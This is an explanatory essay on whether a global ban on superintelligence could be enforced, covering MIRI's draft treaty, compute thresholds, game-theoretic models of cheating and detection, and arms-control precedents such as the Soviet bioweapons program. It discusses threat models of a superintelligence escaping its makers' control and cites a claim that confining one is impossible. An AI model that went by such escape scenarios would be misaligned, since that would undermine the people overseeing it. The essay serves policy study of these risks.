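# Is AI Containment Practical? The Problem of Enforcing a Global Agreement

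## What AI containment means and why enforcement is the objection

AI containment is a policy of stopping or strictly limiting the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence worldwide. Its supporters are usually concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. They fear that people would lose control of such a system, or that someone would use it to do enormous harm, and they want states to agree on limits before anyone builds superintelligence.

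The policy is different from confining a single AI system so that it cannot act on the outside world, and from the Cold War strategy of containing the Soviet Union. Research on confining single systems is also called containment, but its results do not apply to the policy. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argued that strictly confining a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because it would require simulating a program that nobody could feasibly simulate. If this is right, it is a reason not to build a superintelligence, but it does not affect whether governments could stop each other from building one.

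People argue about whether containment is desirable, largely because they disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Whatever the danger, the main practical objection is that an agreement among the leading states to stop developing it would fail, because violators could hide or go unpunished when found, and because the banned systems would get easier to build every year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among those who consider a halt infeasible.

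### Suleyman's contradiction

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, made containment the central idea of *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. An excerpt from the book, *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023), defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies at any stage". This is wider than a ban, because a society could have the ability and seldom use it. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) wrote that the aim was to keep the technology safe and controlled, not to stop it. But he also wanted humanity to be capable, "at the limit, of saying no", and a worldwide ban on superintelligence is that extreme case.

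Suleyman doubts that anyone can contain AI. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs note in *AI's Wave*, their review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, that its first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), the interviewer suggested to Suleyman that he was arguing for containment while also calling it, to some extent, impossible, and he agreed.

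Suleyman argues partly from history that useful technologies get cheaper and spread. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay he recalls that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later, and that Carl Benz sold only 69 cars in the first eight years after inventing the automobile, but the world went on to build more than two billion internal combustion engines. These examples show that technologies spread by default, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a technology's main producers jointly try to stop it. Nuclear weapons come closer to that situation, and Suleyman has to count them as a partial exception, though an uneasy one, given the thousands of warheads still in place and the long list of near-accidents. He told Marketplace that the comparison offers little comfort for AI, because nuclear weapons are expensive and complicated and need dangerous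 radioactive material, while AI software is cheap and available to millions of people. In 2023 he thought about 20 organisations could train really powerful models, and he said 200 million people might be able to within a decade.

The rest of his case concerns the nature of AI. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, another excerpt from the book, asks whether a technology one hopes to contain has many uses, whether it has a substitute, and whether it gives a state a large strategic advantage. AI is hard to contain on all three counts. Far more people have a reason to want a computer, which has countless uses, than a nuclear weapon, which has one. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. Chemical weapons give a state little advantage, whereas a lead in AI promises both wealth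 and military strength, which makes it harder to refuse. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, reduce his argument to four features that make a technology hard to contain: general use, very fast evolution, the power it gives small actors against large ones, and growing autonomy. They think he relies too heavily on the nation-state as the remedy. If anyone can eventually use what American or Chinese laboratories invent, no single state can contain it, so containment has to be international.

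Suleyman grants that one item on his list helps containment in the near term, because advanced chips depend on highly concentrated materials, machines and know-how. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he similarly said that human control would remain possible because AI runs on physical chips and fibre-optic cables. Detailed proposals for enforcing a ban start from the concentrated chip supply, which gets little emphasis in his otherwise pessimistic book.

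Suleyman wants regulation but does not believe it will be enough. He argues that laws do not stop determined bad actors, offer no substitute for the financial rewards and, above all, do not reduce the strategic pressure. Every government wants to restrain the technology and also wants to be first with it, and international treaties, he writes, "all too often fail". He still calls for this generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty. Mitcham and Fuchs are skeptical, and they raise the enforcement objection by asking whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development elsewhere.

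Suleyman's later conduct illustrates the pull he describes. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) still called containment necessary and said he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how to guarantee safety. He described a collective action problem in which less safe projects may move faster than careful ones. The same essay announced his team at Microsoft, which aims to build a form of superintelligence restricted to particular domains and with limited autonomy.

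### What a ban would measure

AI developers train a model by having computers process a huge quantity of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. One complete computation of this kind is a training run, and the processing power it uses is called compute. Researchers measure the size of a run in arithmetic operations, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP means a one followed by 24 zeros.

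Almost all of this work happens on AI chips, specialised processors that carry out many operations at once. The usual yardstick is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. It performs about 10^15 operations a second in a common number format. An "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with the same performance.

A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a developer must report a training run, or may not carry it out at all. Regulators would presumably prefer to forbid dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Compute is easier to regulate because a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance and an inspector can count chips. The threshold is a stand-in for danger, so it works only as long as dangerous models need more compute than it allows.

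Proposals of this kind concentrate on training because running a finished model takes much less hardware. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Barnett (2026) gives a rough estimate that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. The parameters of the largest models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Because a state that trained a dangerous model and then deleted every copy might be unable to prove this to its rivals, a ban has to take effect before the model exists.

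Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, for instance by inspecting data centers or examining satellite images. Enforcement covers everything that makes parties comply, including verification and the consequences of a violation. A treaty can have good verification but poor enforcement, as when everyone knows that a state is cheating and nobody can make it stop. Timely detection links the two. It means finding a violation early enough for others to act before the violator reaches its goal. Timing is unusually important for a ban on superintelligence, because proof that arrives a month after a successful training run may be of very little use.

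### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument that nobody could enforce containment runs as follows.

1. A ban works only if nearly every actor capable of building superintelligence keeps it.
2. Some of those actors gain by cheating, or believe they would.
3. Cheaters can hide what they are doing.
4. The available punishments are too weak to deter or too dangerous to use.
5. The task grows harder with time.

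Therefore even a coordinated act by the leading states would fail.

The conclusion does not need all five premises. The first two explain why a ban would need enforcing. Given those, either the third or the fourth is enough to defeat a ban, since a ban fails if violations go unnoticed or unpunished. A defender of containment therefore has to answer both. The fifth adds that a regime that could work this year might not work in five years. One can test each premise separately, with different evidence. The history of arms control helps show whether violations can be hidden and whether they would be punished. Estimates of what inspectors can see apply only to hiding, and measurements of how much compute AI needs help show how long a ban could work.

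AI containment may require nearly universal compliance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a fairly good reputation even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb, because most people think a world with nine nuclear powers is better than one with thirty. People who think a superintelligence would escape its makers and kill everyone can't accept even a few exceptions. In a post about countries that stay outside an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that one reckless project in one such country could cancel out the restraint of all the others. Universal compliance matters less if delay is valuable in itself. Suleyman thinks it is, and his book, as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, says that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". On that view, a ban that some countries evade is still worth something.

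The second premise depends on beliefs as much as on facts. If building superintelligence would destroy the builder, a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. But governments may not believe it, and the MIRI team's post describes what could follow. A state that thinks it can build superintelligence before anyone can stop it may try, and other states that notice and doubt they can prevent it may drop the agreement and race too. Companies have a related reason to push ahead, since they would profit from success but would not pay for the damage if it led to catastrophe.

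Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide because they need buildings and electricity. Barnett reports that the vast majority of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, which makes most of it fairly easy to find. But a violator needs only enough untracked chips for one large training run, so a regime could account for nearly all the world's chips and still miss enough for such a run. States would also have to show their rivals that nothing is hidden in military sites where they do not want foreign inspectors. Research ideas are even harder to monitor because they need no building.

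Punishment depends on who is cheating. The MIRI team cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered crippling sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear program foreign powers have repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea's case shows that other states will impose heavy penalties, but also that these may not be enough, since it still has its weapons. Neither example shows what other states would do if the violator were the United States or China, both of which have large nuclear arsenals and could retaliate.

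The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years; at the high end, it would take about fourteen months to get there. Barnett also classifies the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how reversible they are. He considers better algorithms almost impossible to reverse and the spread of chips difficult to reverse. He considers a refusal by states to accept inspection, or a lack of credible deterrence, reversible. If he is right, governments could address the political obstacles to a ban later, but would need to address the technical ones before they become hard to reverse.

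### The most detailed draft of a ban

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at Barnett's institute, MIRI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the fullest version of what MIRI thinks governments should sign. MIRI later revised it. Because MIRI wants this ban, its admissions of difficulty should carry more weight than its optimism about enforcement.

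The draft sets up a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China. It does not assume that they trust each other. Its target is AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but since nobody knows where on the road to such a system the point of no return lies, it halts general progress well short of that. People could go on using existing AI systems, and developers could go on building specialised ones, for medicine or self-driving cars for example. The main limits are these:

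- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may carry out a training run.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors on the spot must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may carry out further training on a model that existed before the agreement.
- Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must go on a register and sit in a declared site, open to monitoring. States would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters.

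The upper threshold is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The drafters set the threshold low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They also saw no way to recall models that anyone could already download, so they set a separate limit on training those models further.

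The limit of 16 chips follows from the other numbers. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a faster number format. Half that rate is realistic though optimistic in practice, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that speed, a hidden cluster just under the limit would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would break the rule by accident. By the drafters' estimate, finding a site with 100,000 chips is easy and finding one with 10,000 probably is too, while 1,000 is uncertain and anything below 100 may be quite difficult. They would have preferred a limit that was easier to police, but they knowingly chose one in the difficult range because a higher limit would let a hidden cluster reach the forbidden amount of computation too soon.

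The calculation assumes that a cheater has one small cluster and uses 2025 methods. Someone could instead link many small clusters over the internet, or find a way to train the same model with fewer operations. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Monitoring would extend to chip factories so that new chips go straight from the production line to declared sites.

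The draft sets out escalating responses to violations. Parties would first ask for an explanation, which the accused state must give within five days, and could then call for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. They could next impose trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks on a forbidden project, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware, all of which it calls "protective actions". A state may leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be a target afterwards.

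Short-notice inspections require consensus in an executive council whose founding members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries keep their own intelligence efforts and giving them everything the coalition's technical staff learn. It also lets a state take protective action without the council's prior approval, subject to later review. In a dispute between the two founders, the formal procedure could therefore stall quickly, leaving each to rely on its own spying and its readiness to use force.

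A common form of the objection is that some states would never join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to sell outsiders chips or chipmaking equipment. American companies design most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that etch the finest circuits. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Members would get access to shared computing power, and poorer members would get help with costs. Outsiders would face bans on their AI services, and members could not fund, teach or otherwise assist forbidden research anywhere. The team concedes that even a few leading researchers who moved to a non-member state could give its program a disproportionate boost. Research there could in principle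 cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, though the team expects this would take a state with few chips many years.

This is a reasonable answer for most countries, which cannot make advanced chips and depend on trade with America or China. It does not address cheating by the two founders, and it assumes they will agree. China is also trying to build its own complete chip supply chain. If China stayed outside the coalition, the coalition would lose much of its leverage.

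The drafters believed the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states put it into force immediately, in late 2025, but they acknowledged several limits. They called their thresholds guesses that needed more study. They cited many past treaties as evidence that governments can set up such arrangements, but did not claim this shows they would work for AI. They allowed that keeping existing chips in service, which preserves the economic benefits of AI, might let a state that broke the rules reach its goal before others could react. They also warned that advances in AI or in the methods of building it could weaken the whole scheme. One such advance is a model that can do AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously do this well enough to matter. Once models do, inspectors have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they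 train it, which is much harder.

They also said that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. They suggested going in stages, from declarations and hotlines between Washington and Beijing, through confidential exchanges about data centers and large training runs, to binding limits. Earlier arms control agreements came about in a similar way, and governments would have to commit to little at first. But this approach takes time, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team itself expects the coalition's task to be easier the sooner it starts.

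## Theory: when a state would keep or break an agreement

Suppose a state has joined an agreement to stop developing advanced AI and is deciding whether to cheat. Let B be its gain, compared with complying, if a secret project succeeds and nobody notices in time. Let p be the probability that the other parties catch it, and S its loss if they do. The expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)B − pS, so cheating is the better choice on average whenever p is below B/(B + S).

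If the gain from cheating (B) is 10 and the sanction (S) is 5, the threshold is 10/15, so the other parties need a 67% chance of catching the cheater to make complying the better choice. If B is 100 and S is still 5, they need a 95% chance. A state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance sees a gain far larger than any ordinary sanction, so only near-certain detection would deter it. The other parties can lower the threshold by threatening a harsher sanction. If S is also 100, a 50% chance is enough.

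But the threat has to be believable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. If a state expects the others to act on only half of the violations they find, its expected chance of being stopped is 50% even if they find every violation. That is too low to deter a state with a B of 10 and an S of 5.

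A strict ban also makes cheating more tempting. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that an agreement limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to zero, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when nobody is supposed to have any. The same should hold for AI. A secret project adds little to a state's position while every state is racing to develop AI, but if the others have stopped, the cheater is the only one still advancing.

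### Catching a cheater in time

The formula assumes that a cheater who gets caught also loses the prize. If the other parties find the project but cannot stop it, the cheater gets B and incurs S, so the expected gain from cheating is B − pS. With a B of 100 and an S of 5, that gain is 95 even if detection is certain. So p has to be the probability of detecting the project in time to stop it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the time available to respond to cheating. Two countries pause AI development, with one of them six months behind. If the trailing country secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because its early progress comes mostly from the leader's ideas, and these run out as the gap closes. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own program and the race resumes. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for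 undetected cheating and 1.0 for a race. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. The figure is low because the gain from undetected cheating (B = 0.7) is less than half the loss from a race (S = 1.5).

The response time shrinks during the pause if computing power keeps growing, since a secret project that starts later has more chips. In Gan's example it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. At the start, it is enough for inspectors to find a secret project in 31 months on average, but after two years they would have to find it in 15. Faster detection costs more, and in the example neither country would pay for an average below 18 months. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from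 the start.

Closely matched rivals have less time. A country that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at Gan's assumed monitoring cost, though not at half that cost. The exact figures mean little because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The shortening itself comes from growth in computing power. An agreement that also froze the stock of chips would remove that cause, but better algorithms could still shorten the time.

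Deterrence also doesn't prevent all cheating. When the chance of timely detection is 32%, a rational government has no reason to cheat, but one that miscalculates and cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, to cut that to 5% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find a secret project within four months on average, far faster than either country in the example would pay for. Deterring rational governments might be good enough for most weapons, but it is less reassuring if a single successful violation could be fatal.

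### One failure is enough

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) drew attention to public goods whose supply does not depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contribution provides, while under the best-shot rule the largest contribution decides the amount. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts international problems in a similar way. As Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book, one capable state could divert an asteroid for everyone, and the world could slow climate change without Monaco, but it can eradicate polio only if every country does its part.

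Containment resembles polio eradication if one uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone. But countries that fail to eradicate polio are often too poor or too disorganised to do it, and others can help them. A country that broke an AI ban would be doing so on purpose, and would probably be among the most capable. Barrett covers agreements about what states should not do in a separate chapter from weakest links.

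One advantage of the weakest-link rule is that it discourages shirking, probably because nobody can count on others to make up for their own failure. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would shirk least under this rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. The result carries over to containment only if whoever breaks the ban expects to suffer from it like everyone else, so a state that expects to win lacks this motive to comply.

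Small risks add up over time. Suppose five actors could build superintelligence, and each has a 2% chance of breaking the ban in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply for ten years is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one breach. With two capable actors, the chance of a breach would be 33%. If the other parties stopped nine out of ten breaches in time, the chance that at least one of the five succeeded within ten years would be about 10%.

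The estimate assumes that the five actors decide independently, but the same events, such as a war or a discovery that makes training much cheaper, could tempt all of them. Their breaches would then tend to come together. If each actor's annual chance of cheating stayed at 2%, this clustering would make at least one breach less likely. If all five always cheated in the same year, the chance of a breach within ten years would be only 18%. But the 2% would not stay fixed. It would rise if the technology got easier to build or if an actor suspected another of cheating, and fall if early inspections went well and the parties gained confidence.

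### What else inspectors would learn

Arms control saves money for both sides, yet states rarely agree to it. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting inspectors look everywhere. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two rivals could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also learn things that would help their side in a war. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

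Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to see the palaces where he lived and question the office that ran his personal security, because that office had also hidden the weapons programs. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

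Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Checking compliance with those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were.

Careful design can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower methods. The United States devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, and three settings are too few to show how often secrecy is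 the decisive obstacle. The cases do show that a state that complies with an agreement may still have good reason to keep inspectors out.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, the computer scientist Daley (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. He considers an agreement milder than a ban, under which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. He places large data centers between missile silos and biotechnology plants, two older cases taken from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). Data centers are big, fixed and visible, like silos. But one cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military, much as the same fermenter in a biotechnology plant can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To check the size of a training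 run, a monitor might want records of chips, network traffic and the work itself. The monitor could also learn from these records how fast a rival can mobilise computing power and how its best laboratory works.

Daley thinks these difficulties make each other worse. A state that fears spying releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the data make violations easier to spot, but they do not necessarily help, because they also extract more secrets from harmless-looking records. A state also has to consider what future systems could infer from the records it hands over today.

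How much doubt to accept is ultimately a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but neither side derived its number from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Daley's main proposal is that monitoring systems should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody has shown it would work against a determined government.

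A stricter agreement might be easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell a military truck from a commercial one, but the economic cost would have been enormous. States face a similar choice with an AI agreement. If they shut down their large clusters, inspectors would only need to check that the machines were off, which would reveal little. The MIRI draft keeps existing chips in use, so inspectors would have to find out what they are doing.

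### If superintelligence would destroy its builder

The analysis so far has assumed that B is positive. B is negative for a government that expects superintelligence to kill its builder too, so that government would lose by cheating even if detection were impossible.

Many people who think containment is hopeless assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes and rejects this view. The alternative is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too, and hunts a hare only out of fear that the other will.

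In an assurance game, a state should keep an agreement if it is confident enough that the others will. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, cheating alone 5, a race 0, and restraint while the other cheats −20. The state should then keep the agreement if it is at least 80% sure that the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues along these lines that verification does not have to be perfect, because the confidence a state needs is always less than certainty. That confidence depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If a rival's superintelligence would kill everyone anyway, being left behind is no worse than racing, so the −20 becomes 0 and the state should comply whatever it expects the other to do. If the rival might control its superintelligence and use it to dominate, the −20 stays and the state still needs to be 80% sure.

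An early model of the race left little room for this reply. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, which slow it down but lower the chance that its AI causes a disaster. In one case, two teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill, and each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Both then take half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams consider each other's victory only half as bad as a disaster, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

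In the same model, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two hostile teams know exactly how capable both are, because a team with a narrow lead cuts precautions to keep it. Inspections that reveal how close two rivals are could therefore make a later race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. But the teams in this model cannot agree to stop, and none of them considers a disaster worse than losing.

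*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. Its two states can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause, and a catastrophe can be much worse than a rival's victory. For two equally capable states that see the prize as winner-takes-all and are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply that both race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where a joint pause and a race are both stable. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

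A state that is behind is harder to persuade, because it has less chance of winning safely. If the leader would win four times out of five when both behave alike, the trailing state's first threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.1. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for the case where a frightened leader pauses and the trailing state uses the pause to overtake it. Their model has no inspections or punishments. If both states pause, one of them still eventually wins safely, so the model fits a temporary halt better than a permanent ban. It does show that racing is not always rational. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the RAND research institute, similarly finds that adding existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

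Believing that superintelligence is deadly may not be enough to make a state keep an agreement, because nobody knows which system would be the deadly one. Barrett (2016) showed in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* that rational players can bring about a catastrophe that all of them want to avoid. A summary of his 2012 seminar, *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes*, attributes this partly to uncertainty about where the threshold lies, which tempts countries to promise too little and then do less than they promised. An AI developer could likewise accept that superintelligence would be fatal and still think that the next model is safe and worth having. B would then be negative for the last step and positive for every step before it.

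Fear of superintelligence also weakens one of the available punishments. In Gan's main example, the leader responds to cheating by restarting its own program. In another of Gan's scenarios, an immediate race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than join it, so the other country has no reason to fear being caught. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Governments that consider superintelligence suicidal would need a punishment other than building it, such as sanctions or sabotage.

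### Checking instead of trusting

States that can check on each other need less trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and which warning signs should make them slow down. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is rational. The inequality at the start of this section expresses the same condition.

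Checking can also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares two kinds of agreement that rely on special chips. In one, the chips provide evidence about how their owners use them. In the other, the chips themselves enforce the agreed restrictions. The agreement based on evidence may be more stable because it is easier to leave. Either side can leave at once, so a state caught cheating soon loses its advantage. When the chips enforce the restrictions, a state that has secretly worked out how to disable those restrictions could build up a lead while its rival was still trying to do the same.

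This answers the complaint that rivals do not trust each other, but secrecy remains a problem because checking requires access. States must also still have some trust in the inspectors and the equipment. Coe and Vaynman suggest having a neutral third party inspect, but add that each side must believe its rival has not infiltrated the third party.

### What delay is worth

If delay is valuable in itself, as Suleyman thinks, a ban should be judged by how much later superintelligence arrives than it would have without the ban. If five actors each had a 2% chance of cheating each year, the first breach would come after about ten years on average. The agreement would probably fail within a decade, but it could still delay superintelligence by a decade because the cheater would only be starting its project at the time of the breach.

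The value of the extra time depends on how people use it. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if they first pause together for a year while continuing safety research, and 7% if they pause for two years. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI defensively. If the trailing country instead keeps going until it finishes, with its own weaker precautions, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%, almost as high as with no pause. A pause may also make development faster when it resumes, because chips may keep accumulating in the meantime.

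A ban on building superintelligence may be worse than none if it binds only the countries that would have been careful anyway. Suppose that without a ban, a careful developer would build superintelligence first, with a 20% chance of disaster, and that the chance would be 60% if a careless rival built it first. A ban gives safety researchers five years, and their work halves both risks. If the careful developer still gets there first, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If the ban stops only the careful developer, the careless one gets there first and the risk rises to 30%. An imperfect ban is therefore worth having if safety research makes progress in the meantime and if cheating slows the cheater enough that law-abiding developers keep their lead.

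### The missing numbers

None of these models can supply the real values of B, S and p. Gan says no evidence guides the value he puts on controlling the technology relative to merely surviving, and his results are sensitive to such choices. With his illustrative payoffs, an agreement holds for the first 19 months. When he uses the 80% risk of catastrophe from his own scenario, it holds only from about month 6 to month 10. When he makes AI much less dangerous, it lasts a few days, because cooperation is then hardly worth the monitoring it requires.

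The models also treat each state as a single rational player, although governments change and officials disagree. Both could help or hinder an agreement. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible.

Engineering and the history of arms control provide some evidence about p and S. B is harder to estimate because it depends on what leaders believe about a machine that does not exist yet. They may not say what they believe, or may change their minds as AI improves.

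## Case studies: whether secret violations of past bans were found

Past bans give some idea of how large p, the chance of catching a cheater in time, can be. The Soviet Union secretly broke a biological weapons ban that had no inspections. Iraq broke the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while inspectors regularly visited its main research site. Factories in China made a banned gas that scientists could measure in the air over neighbouring countries. Other states eventually discovered all three violations, but by different means and after long delays.

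### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in effect since March 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Britain's draft would also have banned research on such weapons and provided for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to slides on the Soviet program from CISSM (2013), a center for security studies at the University of Maryland. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

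When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. It had been developing them since the 1920s and had recently decided to expand the work. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Ovchinnikov promoted genetic engineering as a source of new weapons, probably because he thought that only a military purpose would bring his science enough money. The program became by far the largest in the world. By Zilinskas's count, it broke international law for more than 20 years, or about 17 if counted from the day the treaty took effect.

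Much of the work was done at a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. CISSM lists five main Biopreparat institutes and 40 other facilities, as well as separate military and agricultural institutes. One plant in Kazakhstan had fermenters that held 20,000 litres. Each Biopreparat institute had two cover stories. It told the public that it did civilian work, which was true of about 15% of its activity, and it told many of its staff that they were working on defences against biological attack. At Vector, the main institute for viruses, only 30 of 4,200 employees had the clearance to know that the work was offensive. One senior scientist later said, however, that only a child could have failed to guess. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were breaking it too.

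The program left evidence in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Carter and Reagan administrations demanded an explanation six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that such questions were harming the treaty, and Soviet officials later toured the United States with a false account of the outbreak. Without a right to inspect the institute, the US government could not prove its suspicion.

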